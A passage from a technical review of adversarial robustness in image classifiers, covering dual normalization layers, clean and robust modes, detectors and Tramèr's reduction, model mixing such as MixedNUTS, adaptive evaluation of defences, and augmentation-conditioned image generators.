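If the two-domain hypothesis is right and mixed batch statistics ruin hybrid training, then using separate statistics for clean and adversarial examples should fix it, and networks that never use batch statistics should not have the problem.

Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they shared the batch statistics between clean and perturbed images but kept separate scales and offsets, robust mode did as well as with fully separate layers. They then replaced batch normalization with layer normalization and group normalization, which compute statistics from one image at a time and so cannot mix the two. Robust accuracy still collapsed by the end of training when the scales and offsets were shared, but recovered when they were separate.

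Xie and Yuille had found the opposite for group normalization. Their hybrid network without a flag kept 39.0% robust accuracy, about as much as pure adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attacks. Theirs succeeded if the network predicted any wrong class, while Xie and Yuille's had to make it predict a randomly chosen one. That makes the earlier attack weaker, so it can miss the loss of robustness that a flag is supposed to prevent.

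In their 2024 study of dual batch normalization, Zhang and colleagues more fully separated the effect of the statistics from that of the scales and offsets. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and let the modes differ in their statistics, their scales and offsets, both or neither. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

| What differs between modes | Mode | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
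|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only one | 88.06 / 49.75 / 7.03 | 93.70 / 29.86 / 0.48 |
| Both | Robust | 82.77 / 51.33 / 46.19 | 61.84 / 31.67 / 23.14 |
| Both | Clean | 94.91 / 0.32 / 0.10 | 94.18 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Scales and offsets | Robust | 81.86 / 50.99 / 44.63 | 60.02 / 30.89 / 23.43 |
| Scales and offsets | Clean | 94.74 / 0.10 / 0.04 | 94.30 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Statistics | Robust | 85.49 / 49.39 / 42.96 | 55.91 / 21.92 / 10.64 |
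| Statistics | Clean | 89.22 / 49.48 / 42.95 | 86.35 / 1.08 / 0.00 |

Ten-step PGD overestimates the robustness of the network with no flag. At 8/255, this network has 88.06% clean accuracy and 49.75% accuracy under PGD, which looks better than ordinary adversarial training. Anyone who ran only that test would conclude that hybrid training needs no flag, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 7.03%.

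Separate scales and offsets restore nearly all the lost robustness at perturbation budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255. Separate statistics restore most of it at 8/255 but less than half at 16/255, so the two-domain hypothesis explains the loss only partly at best.

At 8/255, separate statistics alone also produced an unexpectedly good single network. The mode with clean statistics has 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for the ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with PGD-AT. Its clean accuracy is therefore 6.30 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.79 points lower, and users don't have to set a flag. This is a single result from a different laboratory, and the advantage disappears at 16/255, but the experiment is worth repeating with several seeds.

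Fully separate layers did better on CIFAR-10 than the tokens did on ImageNet. Clean mode reached 94.91% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for a vanilla ResNet-18 in the same study. Robust mode reached 46.19%, close to what Wang and colleagues got from pure adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a network at 16/255 with the statistics swapped, so that perturbed images used the statistics of clean images and clean images used those of perturbed images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, about the same as with the matching statistics. If the two kinds of image needed different statistics, swapping them should have lowered accuracy substantially.

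Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence that clean and adversarial images belong to two separate domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the statistics of their two sets of normalization layers and found them far apart. But each set also had its own scales and offsets, which change the inputs to later layers. When Zhang and colleagues passed clean and perturbed images through the same scales and offsets, the statistics were nearly the same. In a normally trained network, adversarial perturbations shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size, even though the noise lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6% and the adversarial perturbations lowered it to zero.

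Robust mode's stored statistics can be computed from clean images, as long as the images pass through robust mode's scales and offsets. At 8/255, statistics recomputed this way gave 46.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.19% for the original statistics. Copying clean mode's stored statistics into robust mode instead reduced accuracy to 9.16%. A developer who recalibrates a flagged network should therefore recalibrate each mode separately.

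Zhang and colleagues hypothesize instead that classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks are separate tasks, and that a network sharing every weight between them does one badly. Giving each task some parameters of its own should then help, wherever in the network those parameters are. To test this, they gave a ResNet-18 two final linear classifiers and shared everything else, including batch normalization. At 16/255, the robust classifier had 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.48% for a single classifier, and the clean classifier had 91.43% clean accuracy. Separate normalization worked better, perhaps because it can alter every layer instead of only the last.

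The same pattern appeared with other kinds of normalization. All these networks had a budget of 16/255, and none of them uses batch statistics:

| Network | No flag: clean / AutoAttack | Robust mode: clean / AutoAttack | Clean mode: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer normalization | 75.12 / 11.80 | 62.56 / 16.90 | 88.41 |
| ResNet, group normalization | 81.85 / 14.50 | 70.27 / 18.30 | 91.82 |
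| ResNet, instance normalization | 92.55 / 1.20 | 52.29 / 16.10 | 92.35 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 92.21 / 1.84 | 58.02 / 12.44 | 91.60 |

Without a flag, the ResNet kept most of its robustness with layer or group normalization but lost nearly all of it with instance normalization. The transformer also lost nearly all of its robustness without a flag. These results suggest that the benefit of a flag depends on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels of the transformer's two modes, so the table labels them by accuracy.

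Adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, much as TRADES does, can also improve robustness without a flag. At 16/255, the penalty raised the unflagged network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%. The network's clean accuracy was 68.86%, higher than the 61.84% of a flagged network's robust mode. However, a flag lets the network keep a separate solution for each task, including a mode with 94% clean accuracy. The penalty cannot provide such a mode because it forces a single compromise between the two tasks.

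The two-task hypothesis describes these results well but does not explain why a fully shared network loses its robustness. The network may learn to recognize the training attack's perturbations and treat those images differently. An attack that leaves different traces would then succeed, which would fit the drop from 49.75% under PGD to 7.03% under AutoAttack. When the mode is set explicitly, robust mode's own parameters are trained only on perturbed images, so learning to tell them from clean images would not help. This explanation remains a conjecture, and Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why 768 parameters make such a difference.

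### Split normalization for ordinary augmentation

A flag that helps with adversarial perturbations might also help with ordinary augmentations such as rotations and colour changes, which also make training images unlike test images. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, tried this with RandAugment, which applies two or three random transformations to each image. They sent the strongly augmented images through auxiliary normalization layers and other versions of the same images through the main normalization layers, which were the only ones used in testing.

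The obvious choice for the main layers is completely unaltered images, since these are closest to the test set. That made matters worse. A WideResNet-28-2 trained on CIFAR-10 with RandAugment and no split had 95.8% accuracy. These are the changes with different images in the main layers:

| Images in the main layers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | −1.6 |
| Random flips | +0.1 |
| Flips and crops | +0.1 |
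| Flips, crops and Cutout | +0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.3 |
| RandAugment | 0.0 |

Cutout blanks out a square of the image. Merchant and colleagues think the network overfitted because unaltered images gave its main layers too little variety. The "clean" images in a flagged network should therefore have no adversarial perturbations but keep the usual augmentation. AdvProp and the two-token transformer both do this.

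Merchant and colleagues then looked for the source of the 0.5-point gain, averaging ten training runs. Mixing weakly and strongly augmented images without any split gave 96.1%. Separate statistics with shared scales and offsets also gave 96.1%, and fully separate layers gave 96.3%. Most of the gain came from mixing the images, a little came from the separate scales and offsets, and none came from the separate statistics. Two years later, Rebuffi and colleagues also found, for adversarial perturbations, that the parameters mattered rather than the statistics.

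On ImageNet, the split raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, however, it raised the WideResNet-28-2's error from 15.9% to 19.1%, because the main layers no longer handled strongly altered images.

Other results are just as modest. Xie and colleagues added a third set of normalization layers to AdvProp, so that images with and without AutoAugment went through separate layers. The smallest EfficientNet improved from 77.6% to 77.9%, and the two largest did not improve. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) added dual batch normalization to AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed versions of an image. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 89.01% to 89.11%, less than the variation between seeds. For ordinary augmentation, a flag in an image classifier adds a few tenths of a point at most, far less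 than it adds for adversarial perturbations, where the two tasks conflict.

### Adding a robust mode to a finished network

Training both modes from scratch takes too much compute for teams that start from a large pretrained model. They can instead freeze the model and train a small removable part on perturbed images. Clean mode runs the model without that part, so it keeps the original accuracy. It also cannot improve on that accuracy, because training on perturbed images never changes the shared weights.

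Robust mode is harder to achieve than clean mode. When Xie and Yuille retrained only the normalization layers of a network with ordinary filters, its robust accuracy stayed at 0%. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) report much better results with an even smaller addition. They froze DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, and trained ten extra tokens to keep its internal features close to the original ones for both clean and perturbed images. Training took 1,600 images and fewer than 200 updates. Across eight versions of the model, the tokens lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about half a point on average. For a large version, they raised accuracy on images generated by AutoAttack from 1.8% to 60.1%.

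However, Pulfer and colleagues generated those images, for both training and testing, by attacking DINOv2 without the tokens. In effect, they attacked clean mode and measured robust mode, so the 60.1% shows how poorly perturbations transfer from one to the other. It would be a robust accuracy only against an attacker who cannot obtain or imitate the tokens. They intend to keep the tokens secret but concede that an attacker might train a similar set, which would be quick. Xie and Yuille's result suggests that accuracy could fall far under an adaptive attack, which would compute its gradients with the tokens in place.

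Larger removable parts are more likely to work. The LoRA matrices that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave a pretrained transformer most of the robustness of full fine-tuning. *Elytra* (2025) proposes LoRA matrices of this kind as a "security patch" that a developer attaches to a vision transformer already in use. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) trains a single LoRA adapter for CLIP on a curriculum of attacks, with no switch between modes. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, its accuracy under attack was 72.86%, compared with 61.01% for an adapter trained with plain PGD, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The attack was probably weak, since an adapter trained only on clean images still classified 29.19% of the attacked images correctly.

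The extra part can also be discarded after training, as in AdvProp. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) does this with a second set of learned "decoy" prompts in a vision-language model. On SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs, its clean accuracy on classes not seen in training was 56.35%, compared with 48.90% for an earlier prompt-tuning method, and its robust accuracy was 39.11%, compared with 32.63%. Training took 9.65 hours instead of 5.83, but classifying an image took almost the same time.

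A network that keeps both modes in use can switch between them quickly and with little extra memory. *Glance* (2026), which does not study attacks, runs a language model with nine billion parameters in three modes, two of which have their own LoRA adapter. Each adapter takes about 0.1 GiB of memory, and a switch takes less than 10 milliseconds. Each adapter mode gave exactly the same probabilities as when it ran alone, so sharing the frozen weights did not make the two interfere.

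## Choosing the mode when an input may be attacked

If a network has a clean mode and a robust mode, one of them must be chosen without being told whether an attacker has altered the image. A person can choose based on what they know about the image's source, or software can choose by examining the image. Other methods avoid the choice by blending the two modes for every image.

### How many attacks make robust mode worthwhile

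The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with separate normalization layers shows what is at stake. In clean mode it has 94.91% clean accuracy and 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In robust mode it has 82.77% and 46.19%. Suppose attackers alter a share q of all inputs and aim each attack at the mode in use. Overall accuracy is then:

clean mode: 94.91 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q

robust mode: 82.77 × (1 − q) + 46.19 × q

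The two are equal when 12.14 × (1 − q) = 46.09 × q, which gives q = 12.14/58.23, or about 21%.

| Share of inputs attacked | Clean mode | Robust mode |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| 21% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 64.5% |

This assumes every mistake is equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as bad as one on a clean image, the modes do equally well when only 2.6% of images are attacked.

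The sum is an unsafe rule for choosing the mode because q depends on the choice. An operator who sees attacks on 5% of inputs would pick clean mode, where nearly every attack succeeds. Attackers who notice this have a reason to attack more inputs. If the share rises to 50%, the system is 17 points less accurate than it would have been in robust mode. Switching to robust mode once the share passes 21% doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can keep the share at 20% and still succeed almost every time. The operator also may not know the share, because altered images look ordinary.

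Average accuracy can also hide an important failure, as when a filter classifies thousands of holiday photographs correctly but lets one banned image through. The break-even share is therefore useful when the disturbances are accidental or not aimed at the system, and as a rough measure of how much clean accuracy robust mode loses. When an attacker can choose when to strike, the operator should look only at accuracy on the attacked inputs.

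### Setting the mode by deployment context

The simplest policy is to fix the mode for each source of images. A company might use clean mode for photographs from its own secured cameras and robust mode for uploads from the public.

Suppose 80% of images come from the trusted source, which no attacker can reach, and attackers alter a quarter of the public uploads, or 5% of all inputs. With the two modes above, this policy gives 90.7% accuracy overall, slightly more than the 90.2% from using clean mode everywhere. The gain is larger on the attacked uploads, where accuracy is 46.19% instead of 0.10%.

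This policy adds no computation, but it works only if the trusted source stays trustworthy. The operator must set the flag on the server, since an attacker who can set it in a request will choose clean mode. Forwarding a public upload through an internal channel would also defeat the policy.

An operator can reserve robust mode for deliberate attacks if clean mode is trained to handle natural corruptions such as frost, blur and noise. Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel (2024) trained such a two-mode network in *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference*. Their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 95.88% clean accuracy and 88.15% accuracy on corrupted images in clean mode, and 51.18% accuracy under seven-step PGD in robust mode. The modes differ only in their normalization layers, so the operator doesn't have to store and maintain several complete models.

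### Letting a detector choose

A detector can set the flag separately for each image. Its hit rate h is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of clean images it flags. If the system sends flagged images to robust mode and the rest to clean mode, the two accuracies are roughly:

clean accuracy = (1 − f) × 94.91 + f × 82.77

accuracy on attacked images = h × 46.19 + (1 − h) × 0.10

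With h = 90% and f = 5%, these are 94.3% and 41.6%. The system appears to keep nearly all of clean mode's accuracy and most of robust mode's robustness.

When attacks are rare, many of a detector's alarms are false. If 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, this detector flags 90 of them and 495 clean images, so 85% of its alarms are false. This matters little for a router, because robust mode still classifies most clean images correctly. The false alarms lower clean accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas a system that refused to classify flagged images would lose about 4.7 points.

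The formula's weakness is that it treats the detector's hit rate as fixed. An attacker can try many perturbations and needs only one that works, either by fooling clean mode without triggering the detector or by triggering the detector on purpose and fooling robust mode. If evasion reduces the hit rate from 90% to 10%, accuracy on attacked images falls from 41.6% to 4.7%. Clean accuracy stays at 94.3%, so measuring it would not reveal the drop.

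On the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, no single classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. A two-mode network can avoid that limit only if its flag carries information that is not in the image, such as the image's source. If a detector sets the flag by examining the image, the detector and the two modes together are one larger classifier, so the limit still applies. On those data, an attacked example can look like a clean example of the opposite class, so the detector cannot tell them apart. Real attacks often leave traces, but a successful attack may leave none.

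Sarkar and colleagues suggest switching modes according to the confidence of the prediction, which requires no separate detector. However, confidence in clean mode can be misleading. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that a standard CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident in its mistakes under attack than in its correct answers on clean images. A rule that switched to robust mode only when confidence in clean mode was low would miss those attacks.

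### Tramèr's reduction

Detectors of adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detection methods. Many of these methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to expect this. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every version of x within the budget ε, either gives the correct class or rejects it. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at half the budget:

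1. Run the detector on the received image x′. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives to that image.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to make x′. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, so it is at most ε from x. The detector never gives a wrong class within that distance, so the answer is correct. Robust detection at 8/255 therefore implies robust classification at 4/255, with clean accuracy at least as high as the detector's.

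Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects many clean images, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

The theorem has conditions that limit what it proves about practical systems:

- The search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't produce a usable classifier, and efficient detection might still be easier than efficient classification.
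- The size of a perturbation must be a true distance, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial sticker, the area it covers, doesn't qualify.
- The budgets differ by a factor of two. Detection at 8/255 may well be easier than classification at 8/255.

Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation does. If a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier more robust than any built so far, that claim deserves as much suspicion as a direct claim to have built the classifier.

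This gives a quick check on a published detector. Subtracting its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's clean error from 100% gives a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy with detection. For the router above, the bound at 8/255 is 100 − 5 − 10 − 5.09, or about 79.9%. That implies a classifier with 79.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, about equal to the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best result at the time without extra data. A detector with 99% hits and 1% false alarms would imply 92.9%. To match that, even the large vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, with 95.76% clean accuracy, would have to lose less than three points to an attack at 4/255.

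Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that budget. An MNIST detector was reported to be robust at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Later attacks broke several of the detectors, though the check itself doesn't prove any of these results wrong.

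Results for detectors with mathematically proven robustness closely match the theorem. One detector had 37% proven robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, and a comparable classifier had 39% at 4/255.

### Turning a continuous dial

An operator who has some idea of the risk may want a setting between the two modes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built a network with a dial, λ, that the operator can turn after training. λ is the weight of the adversarial loss, so it equals 1 − α in the hybrid loss. It varies during training, and the network receives it as an input:

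1. For each training image, draw λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. Convert λ into a list of 128 numbers, and use small auxiliary networks to turn that list into a scale and an offset for each feature.
3. Apply these scales and offsets after every normalization layer.
4. Train on the hybrid loss, with the same λ that the network received.

Separate normalization layers are still necessary. The network uses one set when λ = 0 and the other for every higher value. With a single set, changing λ had little effect on SVHN. As λ fell from 1 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD stayed between 61.8% and 62.6%, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%.

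With two sets, the same network ranged from 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under seven-step PGD to 97.07% clean accuracy and 37.32% under PGD. At values of λ not used in training, it did about as well as networks trained specifically for those values. The extra layers add about 1.7% to the computation for a ResNet-34, according to figures for a variant that can also change its width.

*Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with two successors on CIFAR-10. FLOAT replaces the extra layers with random noise added to the weights in robust mode. SMART, which the paper introduces, also gives each mode its own subset of the weights in later layers, and these subsets partly overlap. Each pair below gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-34.

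| Method | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Parameters | Extra operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 94.81 / 0.84 | 87.43 / 55.72 | at least 2× | none |
| Once-for-all training | 92.82 / 21.72 | 88.15 / 53.67 | 1.47× | 15 million multiply-adds |
| FLOAT | 95.22 / 21.97 | 89.01 / 56.31 | 1× | 21 million additions at λ = 1 |
| SMART | 95.26 / 19.36 | 89.04 / 57.84 | 0.54× | 11 million additions at λ = 1 |

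The robust accuracies need a stronger test, because all of them come from PGD, and Wang and colleagues added only longer PGD runs and attacks related to FGSM. A network trained on a mixture of losses can look much more robust under PGD than it is, as happened with the unflagged network of Zhang and colleagues. The values of about 20% at λ = 0 look particularly doubtful, since the clean mode of Zhang and colleagues had 0.32% even under PGD. FLOAT and SMART also have random noise in their weights, which makes each gradient unreliable, so an attacker would average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

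When a network has an adjustable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, the operator still has to decide where to set it. The adjustment helps when the risk of attack changes gradually, or when a team wants to see the whole range of trade-offs without training a network for each.

### Averaging the two modes' parameters

A network that already has two modes can get a dial without further training. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the mode-specific parameters of their vision transformer, a technique they call an adversarial model soup:

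parameters in use = β × φ_clean + (1 − β) × φ_adv

The network is in clean mode at β = 1 and robust mode at β = 0. Only the classification token differs between modes, so the operator can average the two tokens once and then classify each image in a single pass, using the same compute as either mode.

The alternative is to run both modes and average their output probabilities, which takes two passes. These are the clean accuracies on ImageNet:

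| β | Averaged tokens, one pass | Averaged outputs, two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (robust mode) | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 82.15% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| 0.7 | 83.05% | 83.62% |
| 1 (clean mode) | 83.76% | 83.76% |

Halfway between the modes, averaging the tokens recovers 59% of the difference in clean accuracy, and averaging the outputs recovers 91%. The columns can't be compared directly at a given β, because the two methods also differ in robust accuracy. Across the whole range of β, Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging the outputs gave a somewhat better trade-off, and that robustness changed smoothly with both methods.

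Averaging the modes works only because they share nearly all their weights. Rebuffi and colleagues tried averaging all the weights of two separately trained transformers, one vanilla and one adversarially trained. An equal average had 0.14% clean accuracy, and moving just a tenth of the way from the robust network to the vanilla one cut clean accuracy from 76.88% to 28.72%.

A soup is a sensible default for an operator who has no information about individual images, but it applies the same compromise to all of them, so clean images lose some accuracy and attacked images lose some protection. A soup can also help with unusual but unattacked images. On a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, the soup at β = 0.5 had an accuracy of 55.64%, compared with 54.43% in clean mode.

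### Mixing the outputs of two models

Averaging outputs also works with two entirely separate models, which lets a team combine the best standard classifier with the best robust one. With w as the weight of the robust model:

mixed probabilities = (1 − w) × standard probabilities + w × robust probabilities

The mixture can correct mistakes on clean images without losing much robustness if the robust model is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Suppose w = 0.8 and there are three classes:

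- An attack fools the standard model, which gives class B a probability of 1. The robust model correctly prefers class A, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The mixture gives A 0.56 and B 0.36, so the answer is still right.
- On a clean image of class B, the robust model slightly prefers A, with (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), while the standard model is certain of B. The mixture gives A 0.36 and B 0.52, so the standard model corrects the mistake.

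The robust model's margin is the difference between its two highest probabilities. If the margin is at least (1 − w)/w, which is 0.25 here, the standard model can't overturn the robust model's answer, even with complete confidence in a different one. When w is below 0.5, the required margin is greater than 1, which is impossible, so a fooled standard model with complete confidence always determines the combined answer.

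*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) introduced adaptive smoothing, which trains an additional network to adjust the weight for each image. This network acts much like a detector, but it changes the weight gradually instead of switching modes.

MixedNUTS needs no such network. Bai and colleagues give the standard model's top choice a probability of 1, so that an attacker gains nothing by making that model more confident. They then exaggerate differences in the robust model's confidence by standardizing its scores, pushing low scores towards zero, and raising the results to a power. Large margins between scores grow and small ones shrink. This transformation has three adjustable numbers, and the method also needs a value for w. Choosing them first requires an attack on 1,000 images, which takes about an hour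 on one graphics card for CIFAR-100 and nearly three for ImageNet. A search over 512 combinations then takes under ten seconds on a laptop.

Each pair in this table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. For MixedNUTS, the attack is adapted to the mixture. The last column compares MixedNUTS with the robust model alone.

| Dataset | Robust model | MixedNUTS | Adaptive smoothing | Standard model | Extra computation |
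|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 39% |
| ImageNet | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | – | 86.18 / 0.00 | 101% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. By the break-even calculation, it beats the standard model when attackers alter more than 17% of inputs and the robust model when they alter less than 90%. An operator therefore needs a much less precise estimate of the share of inputs attacked than with a two-mode switch. The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are smaller. Adaptive smoothing has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but loses 3.95 points of robust accuracy, and it needs 51% more computation than the robust model.

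Running two models also means storing both. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 266.9 million for the robust model alone. Some of its advantage comes from the large additional image collection used to train its standard model. The method is attractive in practice because a team can add a strong pretrained classifier like this one to a robust model without retraining either.

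### Testing the whole system

A router or mixture can pass a standard test because the attack wasn't designed against the whole system. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) is an unusually clear example because it tests its own defence with attacks designed to break it. The defence adds a detector and a correction to CLIP. It flips and rotates each image to make five copies, then measures how CLIP's internal representation moves between each copy and the original. If the five movements point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its representation along that direction. Otherwise it makes no correction. Classifying 1,000 images takes 18.4 seconds with ATAC, compared with 3.6 seconds with plain CLIP.

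Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy on attacked images across 13 datasets, but only 60.20% on clean ones. A system that does better on attacked images than on clean ones is probably exploiting a quirk of the attack. PGD uses the true label to push the image away from its class, and Su and Balogh found that ATAC recovers that direction and reverses it. Against a version of PGD that aims for a particular wrong class, and so never uses the true label, ATAC's accuracy was 35.44% on six of the datasets. Raising the budget to 127.5/255 increased accuracy to 88.74%. At that budget an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no defence could be that accurate against the strongest possible attack.

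Su and Balogh then attacked the detector and the correction together. One attack aimed to fool CLIP without triggering the correction. The other triggered the correction and maximized the error of the final answer. Across six datasets, average accuracy fell from 76.67% under ordinary PGD to 24.25% under the first attack and 7.21% under the second. The true robust accuracy is at most 7.21%, since an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

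MixedNUTS held up much better under adaptive attacks. Its all-or-nothing standard model has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues built a smooth substitute for the mixture, used its gradients to create perturbations, and tested them on the real system. This lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 41.80%. When the substitute kept the full transformation of the robust model's scores, which can flatten gradients, accuracy was a misleadingly high 42.97%. A second attack, which ran the real mixture but calculated gradients through the substitute, gave 41.91%. The margin rule predicts a similar figure, about 42.0%, because Bai and colleagues chose the settings so that 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under attack would have a sufficient margin.

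An adaptive test of any switchable system can follow the same pattern:

1. Treat the detector, the modes and any mixing as one classifier, and assume that the attacker knows all of it, including thresholds and dial settings.
2. Attack each route separately. For a router, search for perturbations that stay below the detector's threshold and fool clean mode, and for others that exceed it and fool robust mode.
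3. Replace a hard switch with a smooth one when computing gradients, but judge success on the real system. If the system uses random noise, average the gradients over many draws.
4. Add a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack. If it breaks images that the gradient-based attacks could not, the gradients are misleading and the attack needs work.
5. Increase the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If accuracy levels off or rises, the attack is failing.
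6. Combine the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, and measure clean accuracy with the detector switched on, so that it includes the cost of false alarms.

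## Flags on augmented data in translation, image generation and language models

When augmentation serves only to enrich the training data, users of the finished model want ordinary output, so the flag can stay on "clean" and nobody has to guess how to set it. Image generators and translation systems are examples, and they show what makes a flag work when no attacker can exploit it. Some language-model developers also mark part of their training data with a special prompt or token. Studies of these marks concern unwanted behaviour rather than perturbed inputs, but the marks can fail in similar ways.

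### Conditioning an image generator on the augmentation

Augmentation is riskier for a generator than for a classifier. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when rotated 90 degrees, so a classifier can learn from it under the same label. But a generator learns which images are likely, so if three quarters of its training images are rotated, about three quarters of its output will be too. Developers of generators therefore rarely used any augmentation other than horizontal flips.

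Jun, Child and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Augmentation for Generative Modeling*, avoid the problem by giving the generator the augmentation as an input. The training loss is the average, over images x and transformations t, of:

−log p(t(x) | t)

Here p(t(x) | t) is the probability that the model assigns to the transformed image when the flag is set to t. To generate ordinary images, the user sets t to "no change". The main network produces an image as a sequence of colour values, and a vector for the flag replaces the one that normally marks the start of the sequence. For rotated and transposed images, the flag's vector is the sum of one of four learned rotation vectors and one of two transposition vectors.

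The usual score for such models is bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value of a test image. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, Jun and colleagues reached 2.56, against a previous best of 2.80, which saves about 740 bits per image. These are their results for a network with 152 million parameters:

| Augmentation | Flag | Dropout | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
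| None | No | 60% | 2.88 |
| Horizontal flips | No | 40% | 2.79 |
| RandAugment | Yes | 25% | 2.66 |
| Rotation | Yes | 40% | 2.59 |
| Rotation and transposition | Yes | 40% | 2.56 |
| Rotation, transposition, colour swaps and jigsaw | Yes | 5% | 2.53 |

Size alone does not explain the gain over the previous record holder, which had only 58 million parameters. The larger network did worse than the smaller one without flagged augmentation, and a network of the old size reached 2.62 with flagged rotation.

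The flag hardly affects this score. When Jun and colleagues applied heavy RandAugment to 99% of the training images, the model scored 2.708 with a flag and 2.715 without. But the generated images had a much better FID with the flag, 21.1 against 42.0 (lower is better).

The two measures give different results because bits per dimension barely changes when a model learns the wrong mixture of images. Suppose 1% of the training images are clean, and an unflagged model has learned both clean and distorted images perfectly, in those proportions. It gives each clean image a hundredth of the probability that a flagged model would, which adds log₂(100) = 6.6 bits per image, or 0.002 bits per dimension. Yet 99 of every 100 images it generates are distorted. Training the unflagged model for a further 10 to 100 passes on clean images did little to fix this, so it is better to add the flag from the start.

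A flag does not make every augmentation useful. On a network with 15 million parameters, rotation improved the score from 2.82 to 2.69. Jigsaw, which cuts the image into four tiles and shuffles them, improved it only to 2.78, despite having 24 possible arrangements to rotation's four. Presenting the pixels in fixed random orders worsened the score to 2.88. Networks with two million parameters also did worse with flagged augmentation, apparently because they lacked the capacity to learn the extra distributions.

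Too many augmentations can also worsen the generated images. The network with the best score in the table, 2.53, had an FID of 42.9, compared with 21.8 for the one that used only rotation and transposition. Jun and colleagues suggest that the network could not condition properly on so many transformations.

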